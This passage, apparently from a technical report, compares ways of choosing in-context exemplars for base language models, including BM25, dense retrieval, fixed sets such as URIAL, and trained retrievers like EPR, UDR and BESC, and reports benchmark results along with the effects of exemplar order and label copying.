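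$$\text{score}(q, d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w) \cdot \frac{f(w,d)}{f(w,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the entry, $|d|$ is the entry's length and $L$ is the average length in the pool. $\text{IDF}(w)$ is high for words that few entries contain. The fraction rises with each repetition but never reaches 1, so repeating one word can add only a limited amount to an entry's score. The constant $b$ sets how strongly the formula penalises long entries, and $k_1$ sets how quickly repetition stops helping. Typical values are 0.5 to 0.8 for $b$ and 1.2 to 2 for $k_1$.

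The wax query and the carpet question share only words such as "how", "do" and "get", which BM25 gives little weight because they are common in a pool of thousands of exemplars. The poem shares "candle" with the query, so BM25 would probably rank it first. An encoder can place the carpet question closer to the query because both questions are about removing something from fabric.

BM25 does better than embeddings when the exact word matters, as with a product name or a programming command. *Unraveling the Mechanics of Learning-Based Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that BM25 sometimes chooses better exemplars, especially on Nl2Bash, where the model turns English requests into shell commands, and on SWAG, a test of common sense.

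Comparisons on ordinary document search are also mixed. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) found in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning* that their encoder, Contriever, beat BM25 on 11 of 15 search datasets, judged by how many relevant documents appeared in the top 100. Encoders have a clear advantage when the query and the document are in different languages. A multilingual version of Contriever can match an Arabic query to an English document, which word matching can't do.

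### Han's system and a larger index

Han's pool contains 9,716 prompts from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Han kept only the opening prompt of each conversation and had GPT-3.5 write a new response to it. This gave the responses a more uniform style and weakened the original data's multi-turn pattern.

The encoder is Contriever, which Izacard and colleagues trained without human judgments of relevance. They cut two random passages from the same document and trained the encoder to give them a high dot product, and to give passages from different documents a low one. The two passages often overlap, so the encoder also learns to match exact words, somewhat as BM25 does. To embed a text, Contriever averages its last layer's token vectors.

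Llama 2, Han's base model, could handle 4,096 tokens at once. Han allowed about 3,000 for exemplars and left 1,000 for the response. The program goes down the ranking, skips any exemplar over 500 tokens, and stops when the next one would exceed the budget. The 500-token limit means at least about six exemplars always fit, and the average was 9.4. Llama 1 could handle half as many tokens, so Han cut the exemplar budget to 1,000 tokens, which fit an average of 3.2 exemplars.

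The program then reverses the ranking so that the nearest exemplar comes last, directly before the query. Han tested the system on 300 prompts written for another project, LIMA, after checking that none of them appeared in OpenAssistant, because the retriever would have found any duplicate and put its finished answer in the model's prompt. The 13-billion-parameter base model beat text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in most comparisons.

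Lin and colleagues built their retrieval baseline on a pool about 80 times larger. They combined UltraChat with Open-Instruct, a group of instruction datasets, and cleaned the result, leaving 800,000 pairs with fairly long responses. They embedded the instructions with MPNet, a general-purpose encoder, and searched them with FAISS, an open-source library for finding nearby vectors. Their program takes a set number of the most similar instructions, while Han's fills a token budget.

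A larger pool is more likely to contain something close to any given query. But its responses come from many sources, so a prompt may mix styles, which Han's single author avoided. The two systems also differ in encoder and test set, so their results can't show which pool was better.

### The order of the exemplars

Base models often give more weight to the most recent text, so an exemplar may have more influence in the last position, where Han put the nearest one. *In-context Example Selection with Influences* (2023) measured this in OPT-6.7B, a base model from Meta, by running groups of four exemplars in all 24 possible orders and estimating how much each exemplar affected the result at each position. Influence grew steadily towards the end of the prompt, but the difference between the first and last positions was only about 2%.

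Liu and colleagues originally put the nearest exemplar first. On Natural Questions, this order scored 41.6, the reverse order 42.8, and three random orders 42.0, 42.5 and 42.0. On Web Questions and TriviaQA, putting the nearest first was slightly better. For programming tasks, *What Makes Good In-context Demonstrations for Code Intelligence Tasks with LLMs?* (2023) reports that putting the nearest last was better in most cases, though a random order sometimes beat both.

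Order can matter more than these small gaps suggest. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared shuffling the same exemplars with replacing them, on classification and mathematics problems. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when they shuffled the exemplars and 2.3 when they replaced them. On the mathematics problems, replacing exemplars had a 46% larger effect than shuffling them.

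Li and colleagues found a good order for a fixed set by trying up to 128 orders on separate test questions. The best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another. A developer using retrieval can't run such a search, because each query gets a different set. Sorting by similarity takes little compute and can replace the search. Putting the most similar exemplar last seems a reasonable default for base models, although the evidence comes mostly from tasks with short answers.

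Putting the nearest exemplar last can also encourage the model to repeat its answer. In *What Makes Multimodal In-Context Learning Work?* (2024), models that answer questions about images gave the same answer as the last exemplar 12% of the time. Moving the most similar exemplar to the front reduced this copying, but the models still favoured exemplars near the end of the prompt over similar ones.

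### Why similar exemplars can help

Retrieved exemplars help partly by showing the model what format to follow. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, GPT-3 had to describe a table of a basketball player's college statistics. The retrieved exemplars described other players' tables by giving their points, rebounds and assists, and GPT-3 did the same. With random exemplars, it gave only the points and invented a senior year at the University of Texas.

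Similar exemplars can also show the model how to read an ambiguous question. When asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 with random exemplars named the Library of Congress. The retrieved exemplars were questions about where other things came from, such as the formula for the area of a circle, and two of the three had a person's name as the answer. With these exemplars, GPT-3 correctly named Melvil Dewey.

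Sometimes a retrieved exemplar contains the answer. One test question asked which garden was the model for the Mughal Gardens of Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence. The pool contained almost the same question, with an answer that mentioned the Persian style. Such matches are useful if the pool is reliable, but part of KATE's gain on factual questions may come from looking up answers.

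Retrieved prompts usually match open-ended requests less closely. One of Han's test prompts asked for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements. Of the five nearest prompts, one asked about the boiling points of elements and the other four asked for poems about unrelated things, including an angry banana. The 13-billion-parameter model had to combine the subject of the first with the form of the others, and it didn't always succeed. One answer was a rhyming poem, but another only listed the ten elements.

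### The copying effect

An exemplar very similar to the query can influence the answer too much. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, studied this with product reviews that the model had to label "great" or "terrible". One review said a music player might be really cool but was not worth the price. The retrieved exemplars included a very similar complaint, and the model gave the review whichever label that complaint had.

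Lyu and colleagues measured the effect by putting the test review itself among the exemplars, sometimes with the right label and sometimes with the wrong one. The table shows how often two base models gave the same label as that copy.

| Label on the identical exemplar | GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

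There were only two possible labels, so a model that copied a wrong label got the review wrong. GPT-J therefore failed on about three-quarters of these reviews, although it labelled about 84% of the dataset correctly when given randomly chosen, correctly labelled exemplars.

Random labels do little harm in classification when the exemplars are chosen at random, but they did significantly worse than correct labels when the exemplars were the nearest neighbours. On GPT-J, nearest neighbours with random labels scored 62.1%, below the 73.2% reached with no exemplars. Lyu and colleagues reduced the model's copying of labels from near matches by replacing each neighbour with the sentence next to it in its source text, and the labels with synonyms such as "good" for "great". These changes raised the score to 80.1%.

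A later paper by Gao and Gao, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), suggests why this happens. They studied three base models of three to four billion parameters as the models sorted sentences into two classes with made-up labels. Attention heads, which move information between positions in a prompt, first store each sentence's class at the position of its label. At the query, other heads match the query's class to the stored classes and copy the corresponding labels. Another group of heads counteracts the model's bias toward the most recent label.

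These models therefore do the task by copying labels from matching exemplars, and they would copy a wrong label in the same way. In one test with six exemplars, Gao and Gao replaced the sentence in one exemplar with a sentence of the opposite class, which made its label wrong. The odds in favour of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 18 on average. Their experiments cover only short labels, and longer responses may also depend on other mechanisms.

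Mistakes in long exemplar answers can also mislead a model without being copied word for word. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a version of GPT-3 solve 600 arithmetic problems step by step without exemplars, and it got 128 wrong. They then used its solutions as exemplars. The model still failed on 46.9% of those 128 problems when the exemplars were the most similar problems, and on 25.8% when they were chosen at random.

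In one problem, the model had to find how long a chef would need to cook the rest of some potatoes. The retrieved exemplars were other potato problems whose solutions wrongly gave the time for all the potatoes, and the model made the same mistake. The result reversed when the solutions were correct. On two datasets with solutions from the original training data, similar exemplars beat random ones, 48.0% to 47.6% and 39.7% to 36.2%.

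Correct exemplars can also mislead the model. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) gives a geometry problem whose closest exemplar by embedding used a different method from the one the problem needed. The model followed that method and got the wrong answer. With an exemplar that was less similar in wording but more similar in structure, it answered correctly. Embeddings mostly reflect a problem's topic, and two problems about right-angled triangles may need quite different solutions.

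Similar exemplars can help even when a model writes them itself. *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (2024) presents a method that repeatedly revises model-written solutions, and its results improved as the exemplars became more alike and closer to the question. However, exemplars that were too similar risked overfitting after just one round of revision, and the researchers recommend mixing related and varied ones.

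## Does retrieval beat a fixed set at instruction following?

Retrieved exemplars do better than random ones and better than plainly written fixed ones. But a carefully written fixed set beat retrieved exemplars in both known direct tests, by Lin and colleagues in 2023 and Hua and colleagues in 2025. Both tests used the same small base model, Llama 2 7B, and in both, the prompts differed in more than how the exemplars were chosen.

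### Retrieved against random exemplars

Han ran the 13-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 with retrieved exemplars, with exemplars drawn at random from the same pool, and with none. In each configuration, the model wrote five answers to each of the 300 LIMA prompts, for a total of 1,500. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from text-davinci-003.

| Model | Exemplars in the prompt | Win rate against text-davinci-003 (%) |
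|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | none | 11.4 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 1 13B, base | 3.2 retrieved | 36.7 ± 1.4 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 10.8 random | 62.9 ± 1.5 |
| Guanaco 13B (Llama 1 fine-tuned on about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples) | none | 76.9 ± 0.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 9.4 retrieved | 78.4 ± 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, chat version | none | 84.1 ± 2.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 9.4 retrieved | 88.5 ± 0.7 |

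Random exemplars raised the win rate by 51.5 points, and retrieval added another 15.5. About three-quarters of the total gain came from exemplars unrelated to the query. Han concluded from the remaining quarter that exemplars should be chosen for each prompt.

The 15.5-point difference is probably not due to chance. If the 300 prompts are independent, each win rate has a standard error of less than three points. But Han ran the random exemplars on only one model, and the choice of model can matter more than the choice of exemplars. Llama 1 with retrieved exemplars did much worse than Llama 2 with random ones, though Llama 1 also had room for only a third as many.

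Length may explain part of the gain from retrieval. Both kinds of prompt filled the same budget of about 3,000 tokens, which held an average of 10.8 random exemplars but only 9.4 retrieved ones, so the retrieved exemplars were about 15% longer. Longer exemplars may have produced longer answers, which model judges tend to prefer, but Han's tables don't give answer lengths.

The win rates also depend on the opponent being weak. Against the June 2023 version of ChatGPT, the 13-billion-parameter model with retrieved exemplars won only 16.3% of comparisons and drew 21.7%. Han counts wins and draws together, which puts the model ahead of Guanaco, 38.0% to 32.3%, but Guanaco had slightly more outright wins, at 18.3%.

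### Retrieved against fixed exemplars

Han did not test a carefully chosen fixed set. Lin and colleagues tested one a few months later, using Llama 2 7B and their just-eval-instruct benchmark, which scores safety on a separate group of harmful requests. The last column and the average without safety are calculated from the published scores.

| Aspect (1 to 5) | No exemplars | Plain fixed | Retrieved | URIAL (3 exemplars) | URIAL minus retrieved |
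|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.05 | 3.32 | 3.98 | 4.22 | 0.24 |
| Clarity | 3.83 | 4.33 | 4.52 | 4.81 | 0.29 |
| Factuality | 3.14 | 3.56 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 0.16 |
| Depth | 2.69 | 2.67 | 3.62 | 3.88 | 0.26 |
| Engagement | 3.09 | 3.23 | 4.02 | 4.65 | 0.63 |
| Safety | 1.57 | 1.97 | 2.17 | 4.29 | 2.12 |
| Average | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.72 | 4.33 | 0.61 |
| Average without safety | 3.16 | 3.42 | 4.03 | 4.34 | 0.32 |
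| Words per answer | 162.4 | 87.1 | 156.5 | 200.0 | 43.5 |

Retrieval beat the plain fixed exemplars on every aspect, with the largest gains in depth (0.95) and engagement (0.79), but URIAL beat retrieval on every aspect. Lin and colleagues conclude that well-written, stylistic exemplars are more effective than relevant ones retrieved for each query.

Safety accounts for 57% of URIAL's lead. The average weights all six aspects equally, and their differences add up to 3.70, of which safety contributes 2.12. Averaged over the other five aspects, the lead falls from 0.61 to about 0.32.

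Engagement makes up 40% of what remains. The judge's instructions describe a highly engaging answer as human-like in tone and a poor one as robotic or boring. URIAL's rules specify an engaging tone, and its exemplars open with a greeting, so the prompt demonstrates the tone that scores well on this aspect. On the other four aspects, URIAL leads by 0.24 on average.

The lead is smaller still for URIAL with eight exemplars, which scores 0.10 higher than retrieval on helpfulness, 0.09 higher on factuality and 0.06 higher on depth. It remains well ahead on clarity, engagement and safety. For ordinary questions, then, retrieved exemplars gave answers about as helpful and informative as those from a fixed set, but less polished.

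### Safety depends on which exemplars are in the set

Using a fixed set doesn't explain URIAL's large lead on safety. In Hua and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark and base model, with GPT-4o as the judge, their fixed set with no example refusal scored about as low on safety as retrieved exemplars (2.81 against 2.75). Their best-balanced set, which includes a refusal, scored 4.45.

A developer could add a fixed refusal to every retrieved prompt, but this might not be enough. Hua and colleagues' plain fixed set combined one of their top-ranked safety exemplars with two factual ones and still scored only 2.55. The wording of the refusal, or how well it fits with the other exemplars, may matter as much as its presence.

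Other fixed sets have done worse than retrieval. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) used three hand-designed exemplars and a standard system message. On Llama 2 7B, this prompt scored 1.98 on safety and averaged 3.51 over the six aspects, compared with an average of 3.72 for Lin and colleagues' retrieved exemplars. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different judges for safety, but it suggests that URIAL's 2023 win may not hold for fixed sets in general. The 2025 paper also tried five sets of exemplars and found that ordinary in-context learning was sensitive to the choice.

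### Why the two 2023 results are compatible

Han found that retrieved exemplars beat random ones, and Lin and colleagues found that URIAL, a hand-written set, beat retrieved ones. These results don't conflict, because random exemplars and URIAL are very different baselines.

An exemplar can help by showing the model how to answer or by containing material useful for the query. GPT-3.5 wrote every response in Han's pool, so the random and retrieved exemplars had much the same style. The difference between them should therefore come mostly from relevance, and perhaps from length. Lin and colleagues compared relevant exemplars in ordinary styles with irrelevant ones in a style their judge favored, and found that style mattered more than relevance.

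This fits evidence that exemplars have most of their effect at the start of an answer. *Take Off the Training Wheels* kept the exemplars in the prompt while the model wrote its first ten tokens, then removed them for the rest of the answer. The win rate against text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval barely changed, going from 42.5% to 42.1% on Llama 2 7B, from 59.8% to 58.1% on Llama 2 13B, and from 62.0% to 62.8% on Mistral 7B. However, Llama 2 13B's depth score fell from 4.37 to 3.60.

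Lin and colleagues' comparison of base models with their chat versions suggests the same, since their token choices differ most in the first few tokens. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice is on average among the base model's five most likely tokens. If a base model already has the content of a good answer and mainly needs help starting it, three well-styled exemplars can help with any query. Retrieved exemplars would matter more when the model lacks the content or the request needs an unusual format. The ten-token experiment used only fixed exemplars, so retrieved ones might stay useful for longer.

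### What else differed between the prompts

A fair test of selection would change only how the exemplars are chosen, but Lin and colleagues also changed the style of the responses, the rules and the refusal exemplar. Their prompts leave out one combination of selection method and style.

| How the exemplars are chosen | Ordinary responses | Responses in URIAL's style |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every query | 3.18 | 4.33 |
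| Retrieved for each query | 3.72 | not tested |

Retrieval raised the score by 0.54 with ordinary responses, and URIAL's style, rules and refusal together raised it by 1.15 with fixed exemplars. Combining all of these would almost certainly score below 4.87, the result if the gains added up fully, because the scale stops at 5 and both changes improve some of the same things, such as depth and engagement. The combination could still plausibly match or beat URIAL. To test it, a developer would rewrite the pool's responses in one style, retrieve from the rewritten pool, and add URIAL's rules and refusal to every prompt.

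The rules are probably the least important difference, since they barely affected MT-Bench scores in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. But MT-Bench doesn't measure safety, and URIAL's rules include avoiding harmful content, so they may contribute to its safety score.

The retrieved and plain fixed exemplars also came from different material. The responses in Lin and colleagues' retrieval pool were fairly long, while the plain exemplars were short, such as a response to the renewable-energy question that only names five sources. The model imitated the exemplars' length, averaging 156.5 words per answer with retrieved exemplars and 87.1 with plain ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, since the model averaged 162.4 words with no exemplars and scored lowest. But some of retrieval's gain over the plain set may come from better responses in the pool rather than from matching them to the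 query.

A control with random exemplars from the same pool would have separated these effects. Han ran a control like this, but Lin and colleagues did not. It matters because random exemplars from a good pool can do as well as a hand-written set, as they did with SkillMix. Zhao and colleagues' main experiments did not include retrieval, so we don't know whether matching SkillMix exemplars to the query would improve on random ones.

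### The number of retrieved exemplars

Lin and colleagues never state how many exemplars they retrieved. They took the "K most similar instructions" for each query, but they give values of K only for URIAL (one, three and eight), not for retrieval. Their diagram of the prompt mentions only "a few more" examples. The method description in their 2024 conference version doesn't give the number either.

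Anyone who wants to reproduce the 3.72 has to guess how many exemplars were retrieved, and the number could affect the result in either direction. With three, the retrieval prompt would have as many exemplars as URIAL's, but far fewer than the nine or so that Han used. With ten, the model would have more relevant material, and probably a wider mix of styles.

### Decoding settings

Generation settings can matter as much as the exemplars. With URIAL's settings, the full URIAL prompt raised Mistral 7B's first-turn MT-Bench score by only 0.39 points, from 6.61 with no exemplars to 7.00, so the difference between a good retrieved set and a good fixed one would probably also be small with those settings.

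Lin and colleagues used the same settings for all their base-model prompts, so the settings didn't obviously favour one kind of prompt. Even with good settings, Llama 2 7B averaged only 2.90 without exemplars.

The penalty on repeated tokens could hurt retrieval more than a fixed set, though. If the software counts tokens in the prompt as well as in the answer, the penalty makes the model less likely to use words that appear in the exemplars. Retrieved exemplars contain more words related to the query's topic, which a good answer often needs. Lin and colleagues don't report a run without the penalty, so the size of this effect is unknown.

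Han sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which means the model didn't always choose its most probable token. This randomness hurts a base model much more when it has no exemplars, so Han's 11.4% without exemplars is probably lower than it would have been with better settings, and the 51.5-point gain from random exemplars is probably too large. The comparison between random and retrieved exemplars is less affected because the model had exemplars in both cases.

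### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 paper, Hua and colleagues compared a retrieval baseline with the other prompts on just-eval-instruct. They ran it only on Llama 2 7B to save on the cost of the judge.

| Prompt | Average | Average without safety | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 2.98 | 3.12 | 2.24 |
| Plain fixed | 3.31 | 3.46 | 2.55 |
| Retrieved by similarity | 3.38 | 3.51 | 2.75 |
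| Retrieved by effect on the model (TopK + ConE) | 3.51 | 3.65 | 2.80 |
| URIAL | 4.15 | 4.10 | 4.42 |
| Hua and colleagues' best-balanced fixed set | 4.16 | 4.10 | 4.45 |

TopK + ConE, a 2024 method, picks three exemplars for each query, favouring those that make the query itself easiest for the model to predict. It did better than choosing exemplars by similarity alone, but much worse than both restyled fixed sets.

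URIAL beat similarity retrieval by 0.77 here, a wider margin than in the 2023 test. Safety accounts for 36% of the difference, and URIAL still led by 0.59 without it. Answer length probably doesn't explain the gap, since answers averaged 229 words with retrieved exemplars and 240 with URIAL.

However, this was a weak test of retrieval. The retriever's pool contained only the 20 factual and 20 safety instructions left after Hua and colleagues had ranked their material. Lin and colleagues had 20,000 times as many. With only 40 instructions, the nearest one will rarely be close to a given query, so retrieval becomes something like a random draw. Retrieval beat the plain fixed set by only 0.07, compared with 0.54 in the 2023 test.

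It is also unclear whether the retrieved responses had been restyled. The paper's appendix defines the pool as the restyled candidates, but the retrieved set scored much more like the plain fixed set than like the restyled ones. If the responses were restyled, the result would be stronger evidence against retrieval, because style could not explain the loss. If they were in their original form, the test has the same flaw as the 2023 one.

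*Take Off the Training Wheels* did not test retrieval, and its experiments also used 2023 models. *Best-of-Better-N* describes a method much closer to the missing combination. The method retrieves highly rated examples relevant to the query, then has the language model rewrite their responses in the format and style the task needs. This is meant to produce better candidate answers, from which a reward model (a model trained to score answers) picks the best.

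No test seems to have compared retrieved and fixed exemplars on open-ended instructions using a base model released after 2023. Newer base models can fit far more exemplars in a prompt, and they may need less help with style, so the 2023 ranking might not hold for them.

There is also no evidence from human raters comparing URIAL with retrieved exemplars, where URIAL's lead depends heavily on safety and tone. Lin and colleagues had people compare pairs of answers to 100 instructions, and the raters agreed with the model judges 87.8% of the time. But those comparisons were between URIAL and post-trained models, and 71% to 75% of them ended in ties.

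## Can a trained retriever choose better exemplars than plain similarity?

On tasks with one correct answer, trained retrievers usually choose better exemplars than plain similarity does, sometimes by more than ten percentage points. Training a retriever for open-ended instructions is harder because the usual training signal is the probability of the correct answer, and these instructions don't have a single one.

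### Why the nearest exemplar may not help

*Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021) gives an example from BREAK, a dataset in which the model must rewrite a question as a list of simple steps. The question asks for the code of the airport with the fewest flights. A retriever trained to match examples with overlapping outputs picked two questions about the destination with the fewest flights and one about the number of airports per country. All three are about air travel, but none asks for a code, and the model got the answer wrong.

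Rubin and colleagues' own retriever picked questions about the code of the city with the most students and the code of the job with the most employees. These questions don't involve airports, but answering each one requires finding an extreme value and then returning a code, as the query does. With these exemplars, the model answered correctly.

A general encoder cannot learn which kind of similarity matters for a task. The survey *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to train the retriever to rank an exemplar higher if it helps the language model. This training needs only inputs with known outputs, so nobody has to label exemplars as relevant by hand.

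### Training on the model's own probabilities

Rubin and colleagues call their method EPR, for Efficient Prompt Retriever. For each training input $x$ with correct output $y$, it works as follows:

1. Use BM25 to shortlist the 50 training examples whose outputs most resemble $y$. This is possible because the correct output is known during training.
2. Put each candidate $d$ alone in the prompt before $x$, and measure the probability that a scoring model gives to the correct output: $s(d) = P(y \mid d, x)$.
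3. Label the five highest-scoring candidates positive and the five lowest negative. Ignore the other 40.
4. Train one encoder for inputs and another for exemplars, so that an input's embedding is close to those of its positives and far from those of its negatives.

The shortlist keeps the number of model runs manageable. BREAK has about 44,000 training examples, so scoring every example against every other would take about 1.9 billion runs. Scoring only 50 candidates for each example takes 2.2 million.

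Suppose the airport question were a training example with four candidates, and only the best and worst were labeled. The candidates below come from the paper, but the probabilities are invented.

| Candidate | Probability of the correct output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| What is the code of the city with the most students? | 0.40 | positive |
| Find the count and code of the job has most employees. | 0.22 | none |
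| What destination has the fewest number of flights? | 0.15 | none |
| What is the number of airports per country, ordered from most to least? | 0.02 | negative |

The encoders then learn from a contrastive loss, which is low when the positive is much closer to the input than the negatives are:

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(x, d^+))}{\exp(\text{sim}(x, d^+)) + \sum_j \exp(\text{sim}(x, d_j^-))}$$

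$\text{sim}(x,d)$ is the dot product of the two embeddings, $d^+$ is a positive and the $d_j^-$ are negatives. Each input's negatives are its own labelled negative and the positives and negatives of the other inputs in the same training batch. With two inputs in a batch, each has three negatives. If the positive's similarity is 2 and the negatives' are 1, 0 and 0, the loss is 0.49. If training raises the positive's similarity to 3, the loss falls to 0.21.

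The program uses the scoring model only during training. At query time, it embeds the query and finds the nearest exemplars, as in ordinary similarity retrieval.

Rubin and colleagues tested EPR on BREAK and on two datasets for turning spoken-style requests into formal commands, MTOP and SMCalFlow. GPT-Neo, a base model with 2.7 billion parameters, did both the scoring and the answering. The table shows the percentage of correct outputs.

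| Selection | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| General encoder | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| BM25 | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Scoring with the correct answer at test time | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

EPR beat BM25 by 6 to 11 points. The last row gives a rough ceiling, obtained by applying the labelling procedure directly to the test questions, and EPR achieved only part of that possible gain.

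Labels from a small model can also be used to train a retriever for a larger one. With GPT-Neo's labels, EPR beat BM25 by 5 to 11 points on GPT-3, which is about 65 times larger than GPT-Neo. When Rubin and colleagues replaced GPT-Neo's labels for BREAK with labels from the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, GPT-J's own score rose only from 31.5 to 33.6.

Much of the benefit came from retrieving an output the model could imitate. On MTOP, 84.5% of the model's outputs had the same structure as one of the exemplars. Of those, 71.6% were correct, compared with 23.4% of the rest. A model can reuse the structure of a formal command almost unchanged, but it is less able to do this with advice or a poem. Gains on these tasks therefore probably overstate how much EPR would help with general instructions.

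### One retriever for many tasks

EPR needs separate training for each task. Li, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Demonstration Retriever for In-Context Learning*, trained a single retriever, UDR, on about 40 tasks, including sentiment classification, summarisation and story writing. They add a short task description, such as "Summarize the text", to everything the retriever embeds, so that it can tell tasks apart.

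UDR is also trained on the full ranking of candidates, whereas EPR is trained only to separate good candidates from bad ones. For each pair of candidates, UDR's loss pushes the better one closer to the input, with a weight of $1/r_i - 1/r_j$, where $r_i$ is the better candidate's rank and $r_j$ is the other's. The weight is 0.9 for ranks 1 and 10 but only about 0.01 for ranks 9 and 10, so training concentrates on getting the best exemplars to the top.

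Li and colleagues also changed how they built the shortlist. BM25 on outputs misses examples that use the right reasoning but have a different answer, so after each round of training they used the retriever itself to find new candidates in the whole training set, then scored those. The table shows average scores with GPT-Neo.

| Selection | Classification and multiple choice | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
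| Random | 47.3 | 15.8 |
| BM25 | 57.7 | 24.2 |
| General encoder | 61.6 | 23.7 |
| EPR | 68.8 | 27.7 |
| UDR | 73.2 | 30.9 |

UDR also beat BM25 and the general encoder by about 10 points on four datasets that were not in its training.

UDR barely beat random exemplars at summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, scoring 21.2 against 20.8, while BM25 scored 18.6. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to summarise from the many web texts that include a summary, so any exemplar was enough to prompt the skill. The same may be true of open-ended instructions, such as ordinary requests for explanations or advice. Selection mattered more for writing short stories, where random exemplars scored 9.3, BM25 12.3 and UDR 17.6.

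### Choosing a whole sequence

EPR and UDR score exemplars separately, although the prompt will contain several. Two exemplars that are each useful alone may be redundant together. As with fixed sets, there are far too many combinations to test all of them.

Gao, Sinha and Das (2025), in *Learning to Search Effective Example Sequences for In-Context Learning*, trained a model to predict which of two exemplar sequences would give a better answer to a query. Their method, BESC, builds a sequence one exemplar at a time. At each step, it embeds the query together with the exemplars chosen so far, finds the best candidates for the next exemplar, and keeps the five most promising partial sequences. It can also stop adding exemplars, so their number varies by query.

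BESC beat similarity retrieval and EPR in every comparison. GPT-Neo, a base model, scored 30% on BREAK with EPR and 38% with BESC. GPT-3, also a base model, scored 68% with similarity retrieval and 77% with BESC on a set of maths problems about tables.

Gao and colleagues also trained a version that ignores the query and produces one fixed sequence. The comparison of fixed and retrieved sets is unusually clean because the same training method produced both. The table shows accuracy on TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model was GPT-3.5, which is post-trained.

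| Selection | TREC (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 55 | 87 |
| Similarity | 70 | 90 |
| EPR | 75 | 93 |
| BESC, same sequence for every query | 79 | 92 |
| BESC, new sequence for each query | 85 | 97 |

Adapting the sequence to the query added 5 or 6 points, but even the learned fixed sequence beat similarity retrieval on both tasks, much as URIAL's fixed exemplars beat retrieved ones. A good fixed set can do better than a retrieved one if the retriever uses a poor criterion.

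### Testing exemplars before using them

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *D.Va*, skip the retriever training and have the language model test exemplars at query time. Their program retrieves the 30 nearest exemplars and sets aside the closest one as a practice question, since its answer is known. It then checks how well each of the other 29 helps the model answer the practice question, and uses the eight best. For a candidate $d$, query $x_t$, and practice question $x_v$ with answer $y_v$, the score is

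$$\text{Score}(d, x_t) = -(1-\lambda)\log P(y_v \mid d, x_v) - \lambda \log \frac{P(x_t \mid d)}{P(x_v \mid d)}$$

and lower is better. The first term measures how well $d$ helps with the practice answer. The second corrects for differences between the practice question and the real one, by favouring exemplars that make the real question easier for the model to predict. Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.6.

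Averaged over eight classification and multiple-choice datasets, Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.3% with similarity retrieval and 75.4% with D.Va. The gain was larger for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which went from 64.9% to 69.3%. The gain was smaller on longer outputs. When the 8-billion-parameter model summarized chat conversations, its word-overlap score was 46.2 with random exemplars, 47.3 with similarity retrieval and 47.7 with D.Va.

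DiSP, the method in *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), draws random sets with one exemplar per label instead of searching for the best exemplars. A small classifier predicts whether each set will lead the model to the correct answer, and DiSP uses the first set that passes. If 21% of random sets work for a query, there is a 91% chance that at least one of ten will work, so recognising a good set is often enough.

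The table shows the average accuracy of DiSP, BM25 and three trained selectors from 2023 to 2025 (Uprise, Se² and SeDPO) on five classification datasets. Se² chooses exemplars in sequence.

| Selection | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 66.4 | 69.8 |
| Random | 73.3 | 77.8 |
| BM25 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| Uprise | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Se² | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| SeDPO | 71.5 | 78.4 |
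| DiSP | 77.6 | 82.9 |

All three trained selectors did worse than BM25, and on Llama two of them did worse than random sets. The random sets were balanced across labels, so they were a stronger baseline than the random exemplars in the older tests. Still, the result suggests that a trained retriever's advantage on GPT-Neo may not carry over to newer models. This paper and *D.Va* name their Llama models without the "Instruct" suffix that marks post-trained versions, so the models are probably base models.

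Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of exemplars matters for only some queries. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Llama answered 63% of queries correctly and 26% incorrectly with almost any random exemplar set. The choice of random set often decided the result for the remaining queries, about 11%.

Signals that take less compute have had mixed success. *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) trained a simple classifier on two features, word overlap and relative length, to predict whether an exemplar has the same label as the query. It ranked among the best of 12 methods on four datasets that sort user requests by intent. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) looked for a signal in the model's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. On base models from the Llama and Qwen families,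 simple statistics of the activations had a correlation of at most 0.33 with how much an exemplar helped. Such a signal would have been useful for open-ended instructions because it doesn't require a correct answer.

### Open-ended instructions have no correct answer to score

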